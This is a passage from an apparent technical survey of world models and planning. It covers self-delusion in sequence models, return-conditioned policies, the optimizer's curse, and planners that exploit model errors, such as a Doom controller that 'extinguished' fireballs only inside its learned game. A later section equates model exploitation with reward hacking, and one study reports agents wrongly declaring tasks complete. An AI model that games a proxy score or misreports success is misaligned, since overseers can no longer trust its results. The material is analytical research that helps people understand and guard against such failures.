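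P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

P(prize | a = 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

Both formulas are correct for the expert. If the model has to choose, it samples each box with probability ½ because it has no information about the prize. Once its choice is in the stream, the model applies the same formulas and predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it chose.

The correct calculation uses the fact that the model chose without access to θ. The probability of its choice, Q(a), is therefore the same wherever the prize is, and it cancels:

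P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (Q(1) × ½) / (Q(1) × ½ + Q(1) × ½) = ½

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

The error does not affect the first choice, since neither box is the better bet. It can do harm later, for instance if the agent can check the other box. The expert never needed to check, so a model that imitates the expert doesn't check.

The correction depends on what causes what. If a host put the prize in whichever box the player picked, the pick would determine where the prize is, and the answer of 1 would be right.

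### Many steps and Thompson sampling

In a longer task, the stream contains all of the model's earlier actions, so the error can build up. After an action a and an observation o, the uncorrected and corrected updates are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The corrected update drops the factor P(a | θ) for every past action. An agent can then learn from the effects of its actions, but not from the fact that it chose them.

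Ortega and colleagues compared the two updates on five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert, who knows which machine is best, plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The table gives the probability, after one play, that the machine just played is the best one.

| | Action counted as evidence | Action set from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 60% | 20% |
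| After a payout | 82% | 43% |
| After no payout | 33% | 8% |

The expert plays the best machine six times as often as any other, so a model that counts its own action as evidence multiplies the odds that the chosen machine is best by 6. A payout multiplies those odds by 3, and a miss divides them by 3. A play that pays nothing therefore doubles the odds, and the model can become almost certain that a machine that never pays is the best one. In two of three sample runs of 20 plays each, the uncorrected model settled on a wrong machine. In all three, the corrected model tried more machines and ended up mostly playing the best one.

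The corrected rule for choosing the next action is

P(next action | do(past actions), observations) = Σ_θ P(next action | θ) × P(θ | do(past actions), observations)

In general, the expert's choice may also depend on the history. A simple way to sample from this sum is to draw a value of θ from the current probabilities and then do what the expert would do if that value were true. This is Thompson sampling, a standard method for learning while acting. It explores because it sometimes draws an unlikely value, and it explores less as evidence from the results accumulates. Under broad conditions its behaviour converges to the expert's, including the expert's mistakes, so in this example it would keep playing the best machine only 60% of the time.

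### Self-delusion and confounded records

In a footnote, Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion "unrelated to the problem arising from observational confounding". The works they cite there deal with models that rely on irrelevant features of their inputs, which is a different fault. The confounding in the hospital and forest examples is much closer to self-delusion. The hidden box plays the same role as the hidden bear, and the formula that predicts the prize with certainty is the one that gave 0.925 for hugging. Ortega and colleagues themselves call θ a confounder, and they note that Rezende and colleagues made related points about partial models.

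A planner with a confounded model overrates an action before choosing it, and so chooses badly, whereas a sequence model goes wrong only after choosing, when its own action becomes part of the input.

Self-delusion can also be easier to repair than confounding. If a model has separate factors for how the expert chooses and how the world responds, leaving out the first factor corrects the error. A network trained only on streams of actions and outcomes has no separate factor to leave out. The same records fit several causal explanations, as they did for the two forests, so self-delusion is then as hard to remove as confounding.

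### Training with counterfactual error signals

For such networks, Ortega and colleagues propose a different training method, which requires an expert who knows θ and is available while the model acts. At each step the model predicts the expert's action and then samples its own action, which goes into the stream. The expert reveals what they would have done, and the loss is the negative log probability the model gave to that action. The training program then discards the expert's action and continues from the model's. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching, because the error signal comes from an action that nobody carried out. For observations, the model learns from what actually happened, which they call factual teaching.

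The method works because the model samples its actions without seeing θ, so those actions carry no information about θ in the training data. Box 1 contains the prize in half of the streams in which the model opened it, so ordinary maximum likelihood now gives the correct ½. The paper proves that a sufficiently flexible network that fully minimizes both losses learns the corrected probabilities for actions and observations.

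DAgger, an older algorithm, also queries an expert about what to do in situations the learner has reached, in order to reduce covariate shift. Its advantage shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. When θ is hidden, the queries remain necessary however good the learner is and however much data it has.

Counterfactual teaching is impossible with recordings alone. If the model opens box 2 and the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to a recording in which the expert opened box 2 doesn't help, because the prize may be in a different place in that recording. Even a data set that contained every possible sequence would have this problem. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues described learning from such data as an open problem that requires assumptions about the hidden variable.

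### Learning from the results of its own actions

A model can also correct itself without an expert if it can act and see the results. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on games in which experts open a 15-switch padlock. The first ten switches have the same correct setting in every game, while the last five vary at random. The experts know the code and always open the lock on the first try, so the model learns to expect the lock to open after the last flip.

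The researchers then trained the model further on its own attempts, labelling them as failures when the code was wrong. The delusion, measured as the divergence between the predicted and true probabilities that the lock would open, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's accuracy in finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the extra training improved its forecasts much more than its play. A model trained only on random play reached 0.05%, which shows that the demonstrations were still very useful.

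The labels are essential because, as Ortega and colleagues warn, retraining a language model on its own output without them will confirm its delusions. In the padlock game, the labels came from the lock, which determined whether each attempt had succeeded.

### Planning by asking for a high return

A sequence model can also plan by conditioning on a desired result. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021. It learns from recordings to predict the next action, given the situation so far and the return, which is the total reward that followed. To use it, an engineer sets a high target return, lets the model pick an action, subtracts the reward received from the target and repeats. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a much smaller network without a transformer performs about as well on most standard movement tasks, so the conditioning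 seems to matter more than the architecture.

Suppose a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while a safe option always pays 5. A sequence model is trained on records of players who chose each option half the time. Every return of 10 in the records came from a gamble, so when conditioned on a return of 10, the model always gambles and earns 1 on average. The recorded players averaged 3, and always choosing the safe option would have earned 5.

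Nothing hidden influenced the players here, and their choice to gamble is independent of luck across all the records. Gambling and luck become associated when the model conditions on a return of 10, because only lucky gambles meet that condition. The method then favors actions with, in the survey's words, "a high upper tail rather than a high expectation".

Asking for 5 would solve this example, but a sensible target is not always enough. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give a game in which a safe action always pays 1 and one of two gambles pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. If the recorded players chose all three actions equally often, then two thirds of the records with a return of 1 show the safe action and one third show this gamble. A model that imitates them earns

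⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17

although 1 is the best average anyone could achieve.

Paster and colleagues prove that a model can reliably reach a target only if conditioning on that target leaves the probabilities of the environment's responses unchanged. A return of 5 meets this condition, but a return of 10 does not, because the gamble wins in every record selected for that return and only one time in ten in the environment.

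The ESPER method replaces each recorded return with an average that luck does not affect. One network sorts the recordings into groups, and a second uses the group label to help predict the environment's next state. The first network is trained to produce labels that help predict the agent's actions but don't improve the second network's predictions. The groups then reflect how the agent behaved instead of how lucky it was. ESPER calculates the average return of each group and trains a policy to act given that average. In the example with payments of 10 and 5, the gambles would form a group with an average return of 1 and the safe choices a group with an average of 5, so no group would have an average of 10.

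The researchers tested ESPER on their gambling game, on Connect Four against a partly random opponent, and on a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048. They compared it with a Decision Transformer and with conservative Q-learning, which estimates action values cautiously. The best possible score in each game was 1.

| | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
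| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper also gives a much lower figure for the Decision Transformer in Connect Four, an average return of at most 0.2, so the size of its disadvantage there is uncertain. In the game 2048, increasing the data from 5% to 100% of five million steps did not improve the Decision Transformer, while ESPER came closer to its targets. ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment to sort the recordings, and its training can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

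### When conditioning on success is sound

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, reaches a more favourable result for tasks that either succeed or fail. Let π₀ be the behaviour policy, Q(s, a) the chance of success after action a in state s, and V(s) the average chance of success in that state. A policy that imitates only the successful records chooses each action with probability

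π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

Imitating only the successes makes actions that succeed more often than average more likely, so the success rate cannot fall. In a one-step task, the relative improvement equals the variance of Q across the recorded actions divided by the square of its mean. If two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, the overall rate rises only from 50% to 50.005%. The method fails by changing the policy too little, which an engineer can notice by comparing the new policy with the old one before trying it.

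This does not contradict Paster and colleagues. If "success" means a return of 10, imitating the successes raises the success rate from 5% to 10%, as Russo's theorem guarantees, but lowers the average return from 3 to 1. Russo warns that setting a threshold on the return can speed up improvement towards the wrong objective. A safer choice in the example is to weight each record by its return. The model then gambles one time in six and earns 4.33 on average, more than the players' 3 but less than the 5 from always playing safe.

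The guarantee also assumes that the recorded actions depended only on what the model receives as its state. This assumption fails in the hospital example, where 69% of the patients who were well after a week had gone home early. A model that imitates these successes without seeing the patients' condition discharges 69% of patients at random, and about 69% end up well. The same model would do slightly better, at 70%, by imitating all of the doctors' decisions. Ortega and colleagues explain more generally that choosing a goal is itself an action, so conditioning on it produces false information about the hidden circumstances.

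A single round of imitation can be far from optimal even when nothing is hidden. Douglas and colleagues describe a three-turn game in which an agent plays a diamond or a heart each turn. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among random players, two thirds of the winners began with a heart, because few of those who began with a diamond played two more. A model that imitates the winners therefore begins with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would always follow a diamond with two more and win. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence, because the model's first move reflects how weaker players would continue instead of how it would continue itself.

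The imitator wins ⅔ of its games, compared with ⅜ for the random players. Each time it retrains on its own winning games, its odds of beginning with a diamond double, and its winning rate rises to ¾, then ⅚, then 9/10. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining leads to an optimal policy in the limit if the original players tried every action. Each round of retraining requires new games, so a fixed set of recordings is not enough.

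### Robot models that generate video and actions together

World-action models predict future images and generate actions. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a tutorial, describes several designs. In one, a video model generates a future image as a goal, and a second network predicts the actions that lead from the present image to the goal. In another, a single model generates the video and the actions jointly.

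Generating the video before the action resembles conditioning a model on a high return. Suppose a drawer jams at random half the time, but the data set keeps only the attempts in which it opens. The model will generate a video of the drawer opening and then the usual pull, whether or not the pull will work.

In *FACT* (2026), short for failure-aware causal training, Peng, Liang and colleagues reverse the order. Their model predicts the future video and a progress score from the action, and the action never depends on either. This lets the model learn the consequences of bad actions from failed attempts. These attempts are excluded from the loss that teaches the robot what to do, but they still train the model to predict the failed outcome and a lower score. At run time the robot can skip the video or use the score to choose among several sampled actions. Peng and colleagues report that FACT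 outperformed many existing methods on simulated and real two-armed tasks, improved as they added failures, and generated fewer false successes after bad actions.

Predicting the video from the action does not by itself turn an observed action into an intervention. If a human operator let go of a drawer because it felt jammed, the action still carries information hidden from the model. FACT's failed attempts come from running a policy, according to Xu and colleagues, whose CureWM also trains on failures. If that policy chose its actions from the same inputs the model receives, the attempts should be free of this confounding.

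How much a generated future influences the action depends on the model's design. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared policies that could read the generated video while choosing actions with matched policies that could not. Access to the video raised success rates by about 15 to 16 percentage points in tests with changed camera positions, lighting and other conditions, but lowered them by 2 to 4 points on a benchmark that resembled the training data.

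The researchers then altered the generated future while the policy was running. Mixing it with up to 50% noise changed the actions by less than 1%. Swapping its two parts changed the actions by 13% to 14% under the changed conditions and reduced success by 24 to 32 points. The generated future therefore influences the robot's behaviour, mostly through the order of events. This suggests that a wrong detail in a generated success may do little harm, although even the strongest noise left part of the content intact.

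A robot's record of its past actions can also introduce errors. *Causal-History Test-Time Scaling for Failure Recovery in Autoregressive World-Action Models* (2026) describes models that keep past images and actions in their input, so a failed movement continues to affect later predictions. Its method, FARE, detects when the robot has stopped making progress, removes the unreliable part of the history and continues from the latest real image. It compares the futures predicted from the full history, the shortened history and no history, then chooses one. Like the correction for self-delusion, FARE removes the influence of the robot's own actions, but it also removes the observations from that period.

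These studies concern false successes, the influence of generated video, and recovery from mistakes. Nobody appears to have measured self-delusion in a world-action model. A test would need demonstrators who know something the robot can't perceive. It would compare how often the model predicts that its own sampled actions will succeed with how often they actually do.

### Language-model agents

In a conversation, the user's words are observations and the model's words are actions. Ortega and colleagues illustrate the danger of treating actions as evidence with an imagined fast-food assistant that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it twice, but the assistant gives the same wrong answer each time the question comes up again.

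Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that cannot identify the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Suppose five researchers are equally likely, and people who name an author in writing are right 95% of the time. Once the guess is in the text, a model that treats it as a person's statement assigns Maxwell a probability of 95%, though the chance is still 20%. It may then add details about Maxwell's work. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains the error in the same way, as a failure to distinguish data the model produced from data from outside.

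The size of the effect in practice is unknown. Ortega and colleagues expect it to be small when the user's text reveals the relevant circumstances, and larger when the text is ambiguous and the model cannot gather more information. Douglas and colleagues expect training on a model's own outputs, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, to shrink it. They tested only small models on games, and named testing full-scale language models as a next step. No published measurement seems to separate self-delusion from the other reasons language-model agents make false statements or persist in mistakes.

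*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer with the help of tutorials. One component proposes actions, and a judge chooses among them by looking at the screens that would follow. Success did not improve even when the judge saw the true future screens. The most common failure was misjudging whether the task was complete, which led the judge to choose actions that ended it too early. The judge had correct information about the future and failed to interpret it. This is a different problem from an agent being deluded by its own actions, although both can end with the agent wrongly declaring success.

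A cleaner test would ask a model, both before and after it writes Maxwell's name, how likely he is to be the author. A rise in probability could come from self-delusion or from a learned habit of staying consistent with earlier text. The researchers could therefore repeat the test, this time putting a randomly chosen name in the model's answer and telling the model they had done so. If the probability of that name still rose, the model's mistaking the name for an informed statement could not be the reason.

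## How search magnifies a model's errors

Search tends to make a world model's errors more harmful, whatever their source, because the plan with the highest predicted value is likely to be one whose value the model overestimates. This happens even if the model underestimates the value of plans as often as it overestimates it.

### Picking the highest of many estimates

Suppose a planner scores 100 plans, each with a true value of 0. Each score is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Every score is unbiased, but the highest of the 100 averages about 2.5, so a planner that picks the highest-scoring plan overestimates its value by about 2.5 on average.

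Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several alternatives and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They call the average shortfall the expected disappointment. To calculate it, let F(v) be the probability that a single score is at most v, and f(v) the corresponding density. All n scores are at most v with probability F(v)^n, so the highest score has the mean

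∫ v × n F(v)^(n − 1) f(v) dv

For plans of equal value and normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, this gives the following figures.

| Plans compared | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |

A short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) shows that the result does not depend on normal errors, or even on independent ones. Let c be the plan with the highest score and b the plan that is truly best. Then

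score(c) − value(c) ≥ score(c) − value(b) ≥ score(b) − value(b)

The left inequality holds because no plan has a higher value than b, and the right one holds because no plan has a higher score than c. If every score is unbiased, the last expression averages zero, so the average disappointment is at least zero.

Disappointment is different from regret. When all the plans are equally good, the planner overestimates the plan it chooses but loses nothing by choosing it. When the plans differ, search still helps. Suppose the true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1. The winner among 100 plans then has an average score of 3.55. On average, half of that score is error, so the plan's true value averages 1.77. A plan picked at random would average 0, and the truly best plan would average 2.51. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, and on its own it is fairly harmless.

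The disappointment shrinks as the plans' true values move further apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They considered three plans with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. For Δ = 1, they reported an expected disappointment of 0.22 in 2006, then corrected it to 0.54 in 2007 because of a simulation error. The planner picks the best plan 73% of the time when Δ = 1 and 98% of the time when Δ = 3, where the expected disappointment falls to 0.07.

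Shared errors also reduce the disappointment. Suppose two equally good plans each have a score that is too high or too low by the same amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, the chosen plan's score is too high 75% of the time. If the errors always agree, this falls to 50%, and the chosen plan's score is correct on average. Plans scored by a single world model share many errors, so ten thousand nearly identical steering paths contain far fewer than ten thousand independent errors. The table therefore exaggerates the disappointment for a planner that compares them.

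Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior estimate of what such plans are usually worth. In the example where true values and errors vary equally, this means halving every score. The chosen plan's score is then correct on average, but the planner still picks the same plan because halving all the scores doesn't change their order.

### Rare large errors

Search can do harm when a few errors are very large. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied a measure that equals the goal plus an independent error, and asked how well the measure correlates with the goal among the cases where the measure is highest. With normally distributed errors, the correlation falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are rare but not negligible,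 the correlation becomes negative and selecting harder lowers the goal.

Suppose the true values of plans have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the model predicts 98% of them exactly. For 1% of plans, a glitch adds between 20 and 100 points to the prediction, and for another 1%, a glitch subtracts an amount in the same range. The errors average zero, but the planner never picks a plan with a downward glitch. If any plan has an upward glitch, the planner picks the one with the largest, and that plan's true value is about average.

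| Plans compared | Chance of an upward glitch | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.4 |
| 20 | 18% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | close to 0 |

Using the model to compare 20 plans works better than using it to compare 10, but using it to compare 1,000 is hardly better than choosing one at random. Measuring the model's accuracy on randomly chosen plans does little to reveal this problem, because 98% of its predictions for them are perfect.

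El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, keeping less than about the top 14% may do harm. Safely keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. A planner that picks the best of 1,000 plans keeps only the top 0.1%.

### Errors that depend on the plan

The rule assumes that errors are equally likely for good and bad plans. In a world model fit to expert recordings, they usually are not, because the data contain many sensible actions and few reckless ones. Suppose a planner compares 50 familiar plans, each worth 0, with 50 unfamiliar ones, each worth −1. The model's errors average zero in both groups, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the familiar plans and 2 for the unfamiliar ones. The highest score averages 1.1 among the familiar plans and 3.5 among the unfamiliar ones, so the planner almost always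 picks an unfamiliar plan, which is worth 1 less than a familiar one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that such losses can grow without limit as selection gets harder, even when the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every value of the goal.

Models can also be biased towards predicting success, which does harm when the bias favours failing plans over working ones. Suppose that 20 of 100 candidate grasps would work, and a model predicts success for all 20 and for 79% of the failures, the share that Xu and colleagues measured for Cosmos Policy before its repair. A planner that picks at random among the predicted successes then succeeds in only 24% of its attempts, compared with 20% if it ignores the model. If the model predicts success for only 30% of the failures, the planner succeeds in 45% of its attempts. Adding more candidates with the same mix changes neither figure, because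 the false successes increase in proportion to the real ones.

### An agent that won only in its learned game

The best-known case of model exploitation comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). They trained a world model on a scenario in the video game Doom where the player must dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. The model compressed each image into a short code and predicted a probability distribution for the next code and whether the player would die. The researchers then trained a small controller entirely inside the model, using an evolutionary method that tries many variants and repeatedly adjusts towards the highest-scoring ones.

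In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting any fireballs in some runs. When a fireball began to form, the controller moved to extinguish it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, notes that players cannot extinguish fireballs in the real game.

How much the controller exploited the model depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness the model adds when it generates the next code. The researchers trained a controller at each of several temperatures and tested each one in both games.

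| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller survived almost to the time limit in the learned game but did no better in the real one than a random policy, which scores 210. Higher temperatures added randomness that made the tricks unreliable, so the controller had to learn to dodge. Too much randomness lowered the real score again. Ha and Schmidhuber had to test controllers in the real game to find that a temperature of 1.15 worked best, because the controllers with the highest scores in the learned game had the lowest scores in the real one.

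Ha and Schmidhuber attribute this failure to the search. The controller usually reached states unlike those in the training data, where the model was wrong, as in extremal Goodhart. It also received the model's internal state as an input, which made it easier to find actions that manipulate the model. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. Confounding cannot explain the failure, because the recordings came from a policy that acted at random and so used no hidden information.

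### A ball through the bottom of a cup

In the Doom experiment, an evolutionary search produced a fixed controller. A planner that searches again at every step can exploit a model in the same way. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) trained networks on fixed recordings of another agent in five simulated control tasks. The recordings came from five stages of that agent's training, so they ranged from random movements to near-optimal behaviour. The planner compared 200 or 500 action sequences in the learned model, began to carry out the best one, and soon planned again.

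In a task where a ball on a string must be swung into a cup, a common failure was that the planner tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. The model had learned that the ball and the cup collide, and it predicted the collision when the researchers ran it forward on a sequence of actions. The error appeared only during planning, when the search found a sequence for which the model predicted that the ball would go through. In a task with a humanoid body, the planner found actions for which the model predicted that the body would float in mid-air.

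The researchers also compared the reward the planner predicted with the reward it received. The planner rarely overestimated the reward when it used the simulator itself as its model. It often did with the learned models, and for the humanoid it did at nearly every step. Planners were more prone to exploit model errors in tasks where two moving bodies touch, probably because a tiny change in position determines whether they collide.

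Exploitation did not always ruin the result. In four of the five tasks, planning with a learned model earned only slightly less reward than planning with the simulator, and only the humanoid failed completely. However, prediction error on held-out recordings was a poor indicator of which models would work. In the ball-and-cup task, models that predicted in coarse time steps earned high rewards and models with finer steps did not, although the coarse models had about ten times the prediction error. Lutter and colleagues explain that the planner needs a model in which the ball cannot pass through the cup, but does not need an accurate path for the ball after it bounces off.

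### Short plans and frequent replanning

Search does not always exploit a model's errors. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) starts from five action sequences proposed by a learned policy and adjusts each by one step of gradient ascent, which changes the actions in the direction that most increases the predicted return. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. On Acrobot Swingup, a task in which the agent must swing up a two-part pendulum, predicted and actual returns differed only slightly over 30 test episodes. Spieler and Behnke suggest that this is because the model predicted only 15 steps ahead and because replanning at every step can correct for mistakes.

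The method has other features that should limit exploitation. It chooses among only five plans, while the sampling planner that Spieler and Behnke replaced considered 512. If errors are independent, picking the best of five overrates the winner by 1.16 standard deviations, compared with about 3 for the best of 512. Making only one small adjustment also keeps the actions close to the policy's own, for which the model has data. Finally, the agent learned from its own attempts, so new data could correct the model when it overrated an action, which can't happen when a planner has only a fixed log.

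The test covered a single task, on which the agent averaged 147 out of a possible 1,000. Spieler and Behnke point out that models of other environments may be less accurate. In further experiments, longer plans or more optimisation steps sometimes reduced performance. In a harder task, Dog Run, another agent's value estimates were too high early in training and too low at the end. Episodes with larger errors in estimated value had lower returns under all three methods of choosing actions. The errors may have lowered the returns, but poor performance may also have caused errors, since an agent that falls over ends up in states for which it has little data.

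Very short plans can also hurt performance. An earlier gradient-based planner with a one-step horizon did worse than Dreamer, an agent that acts without planning, on three of four tasks. Dream-MPC, which plans 15 steps ahead, did better than Dreamer on all four. The two planners differ in several ways, but Spieler and Behnke attribute much of the earlier planner's poor performance to its short horizon.

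### Planner overfitting

Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare exploitation with overfitting in statistics. A flexible curve can fit the noise in a small sample, and a planner with many policies to choose from can fit the errors in a model. They prove that if a planner picks the model's favourite from a restricted set of policies, its loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

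(loss from the restriction) + 2 × (largest gap between predicted and true value in the set)

The factor of 2 arises because the model may overrate the policy it ranks highest and underrate the one that is truly best. Allowing more policies can only reduce the first term and increase the second, so an intermediate number is often best, as with the 20 plans in the glitch example.

The second term has a bound of its own if the engineer has enough data. Suppose there are k combinations of state and action, with n independent samples of each, and N policies in the set. With probability at least 1 − p, the second term is no more than

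(2R / (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2kN / p) / 2n)

where R is the largest reward and γ the discount factor. The number of policies matters only through its logarithm. With ten states, two actions and p = 0.05, going from about a thousand policies to a million raises the bound by 23%. The length of the plan matters far more. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is called the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that count, and doubling it makes the bound four times as large.

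Arumugam and colleagues therefore tested shorter horizons, repeating an earlier experiment by other researchers. They generated random environments with ten states, fit a model to between 5 and 50 short recordings of random behaviour in each, and planned with various discount factors, where a lower factor means a shorter effective horizon. The true discount factor was 0.99, but planning with a lower one gave better results in the real environment, and the best value rose with the amount of data. They got a similar pattern when they planned as if some actions would be random, which makes it harder to exploit a precise sequence of errors.

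### A theorem about reversed preferences

All these results concern the size of a model's errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks instead whether a model ranks policies in the right order. Let J(π) be the true expected total reward of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) the total that the model predicts. The paper calls the model exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

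The hospital's model is exploitable because it ranks discharging everyone above keeping everyone in, although keeping everyone in leaves more patients well.

The main theorem shows that almost every imperfect model is exploitable when the planner can choose freely among policies. The two exceptions are trivial models, which predict the same value for every policy, and models equivalent to the world, which rank all policies correctly even if the predicted values are wrong. Any other model is exploitable on every policy set that contains an open region, meaning some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to it.

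In the proof, a policy is a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of each action in each state. The gradient ∇J points in the direction in which small changes improve the true value fastest, and ∇Ĵ does the same for the predicted value. A small change v alters the two values by about ∇J · v and ∇Ĵ · v. If the gradients point in different directions, some v raises one value and lowers the other. A small step along v and a small step the opposite way then give two policies, one with the higher true value and the other with the higher predicted value.

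A model can avoid this only if the two gradients point in the same direction wherever both are nonzero in the region. Each value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so its behavior in any small region determines its behavior everywhere. Gradients that agree in the region must therefore agree for all policies. From this the paper shows that the model ranks every pair of policies correctly and is equivalent to the world, which is one of the two exceptions.

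### What a reversed preference implies

The theorem shows that a reversal exists, but not that it is large or that a planner will act on it. Suppose a car meets two junctions on every trip. Braking at the first is worth 2 points and braking at the second is worth 1, but the model estimates the second at 1.1. We can compare three policies.

| Policy | True value | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|
| Always brake at the first junction, brake 81% of the time at the second | 2.81 | 2.891 |
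| Brake 90% of the time at the first junction, always brake at the second | 2.80 | 2.90 |
| Always brake at both | 3.00 | 3.10 |

The model ranks the top two policies in the wrong order, so it is exploitable. This error lowers the score by 0.01 points. A planner that can choose any policy never picks either of these two, because always braking is best in both the model and the world.

If the policy that the model ranks highest does worse in the world than one it ranks strictly lower, the two form a reversal. All harmful exploitation therefore involves a reversal, but many reversals are harmless. According to the paper, small, rare reversals are unlikely to raise serious safety concerns.

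The paper proves that reversals remain even when the planner is restricted to policies whose value is within any fixed margin of the best, or to policies that are nearly deterministic. With a finite list of policies, reversals are sometimes avoidable, but the researchers found no general conditions that guarantee they can be avoided. The theorem covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent sees the full state.

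### The relation to reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well on the reward that engineers wrote down but badly on what they wanted. Joar Skalse and colleagues defined it similarly in 2022, as two reward functions ranking a pair of policies in opposite orders. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that every case of model exploitation corresponds to a case of reward hacking. Suppose policy π earns more reward in the real environment, but π′ earns more in the model. A new reward can then be defined for each action in each state as how much more often π′ takes that action there than π does when both run in the real environment, with later steps counting for less. This reward ranks π′ above π in the real environment, reversing the original reward's ranking. A planner that chooses π′ over π because its model is wrong therefore makes the same choice as a planner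 with a perfect model and the wrong reward.

A wrong reward can cause mistakes that a wrong world model could not. If the true reward is 1 for every left turn but the written reward is 1 for every right turn, an agent can hack the written reward by always turning right. A wrong model of what follows a turn could not cause this mistake, because the total reward depends only on the turns. The world model and the reward therefore have to be checked separately.

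### The safe horizon

Since small reversals are almost unavoidable, the paper also asks when large ones are impossible. It calls a model ε-exploitable if there are two policies that the world and the model rank in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε. It measures the model's error by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the predicted and true probability of any set of next states. The worst-case error δ is the largest such distance over all states and actions. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than ε exists as long as the effective horizon is at most

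H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the square root is √400 = 20, so H = (2 + 20) / 2 = 11 steps. With δ = 0.001, the root is about 63.2 and H is about 33. Cutting the model's error to a tenth only triples the allowed plan length, because H grows roughly as √(ε/δ).

The derivation starts from a known bound on how far the predicted and true values of one policy can differ. For an effective horizon h, the difference is at most

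B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

A reversal larger than ε can occur only if the model's errors on the two policies total more than 2ε. Each error is at most B, so such a reversal is impossible if B is no larger than ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the formula.

A two-state example shows that the formula cannot be improved without further assumptions. A machine earns 1 point per step until it breaks, and it never restarts. Pressing the green button is safe, but each press of the red button breaks the machine with probability 0.01. The model swaps the two buttons, so its worst-case error is only 0.01. It predicts that pressing red is safe, and the planner always presses red.

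| Effective horizon | True value of always pressing green | True value of always pressing red |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 |

The same small error makes the planner lose exactly the tolerated 1 point at 11 steps, but more than 90% of the reward at 1,000 steps.

The formula gives an upper bound on the size of a reversal, and most models will do better than it allows. The paper compares the bound with the actual reversals in some three-state examples with an effective horizon of 10. For two of the models, the bound was between 8 and 9, but the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35. The model with the larger reversal had the smaller worst-case error, 0.64 compared with 0.81, so a lower worst-case error does not always mean a safer model.

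The total variation distance is also a poor fit for models that predict positions or images. Suppose such a model predicts with certainty that a cup will be one millimetre to the left of where it ends up. The predicted and true distributions do not overlap, so δ = 1. The formula therefore allows a horizon of only 1 + ε, or 2 steps for ε = 1, even though most planners could ignore an error of one millimetre.

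### Why passive data cannot supply the worst-case error

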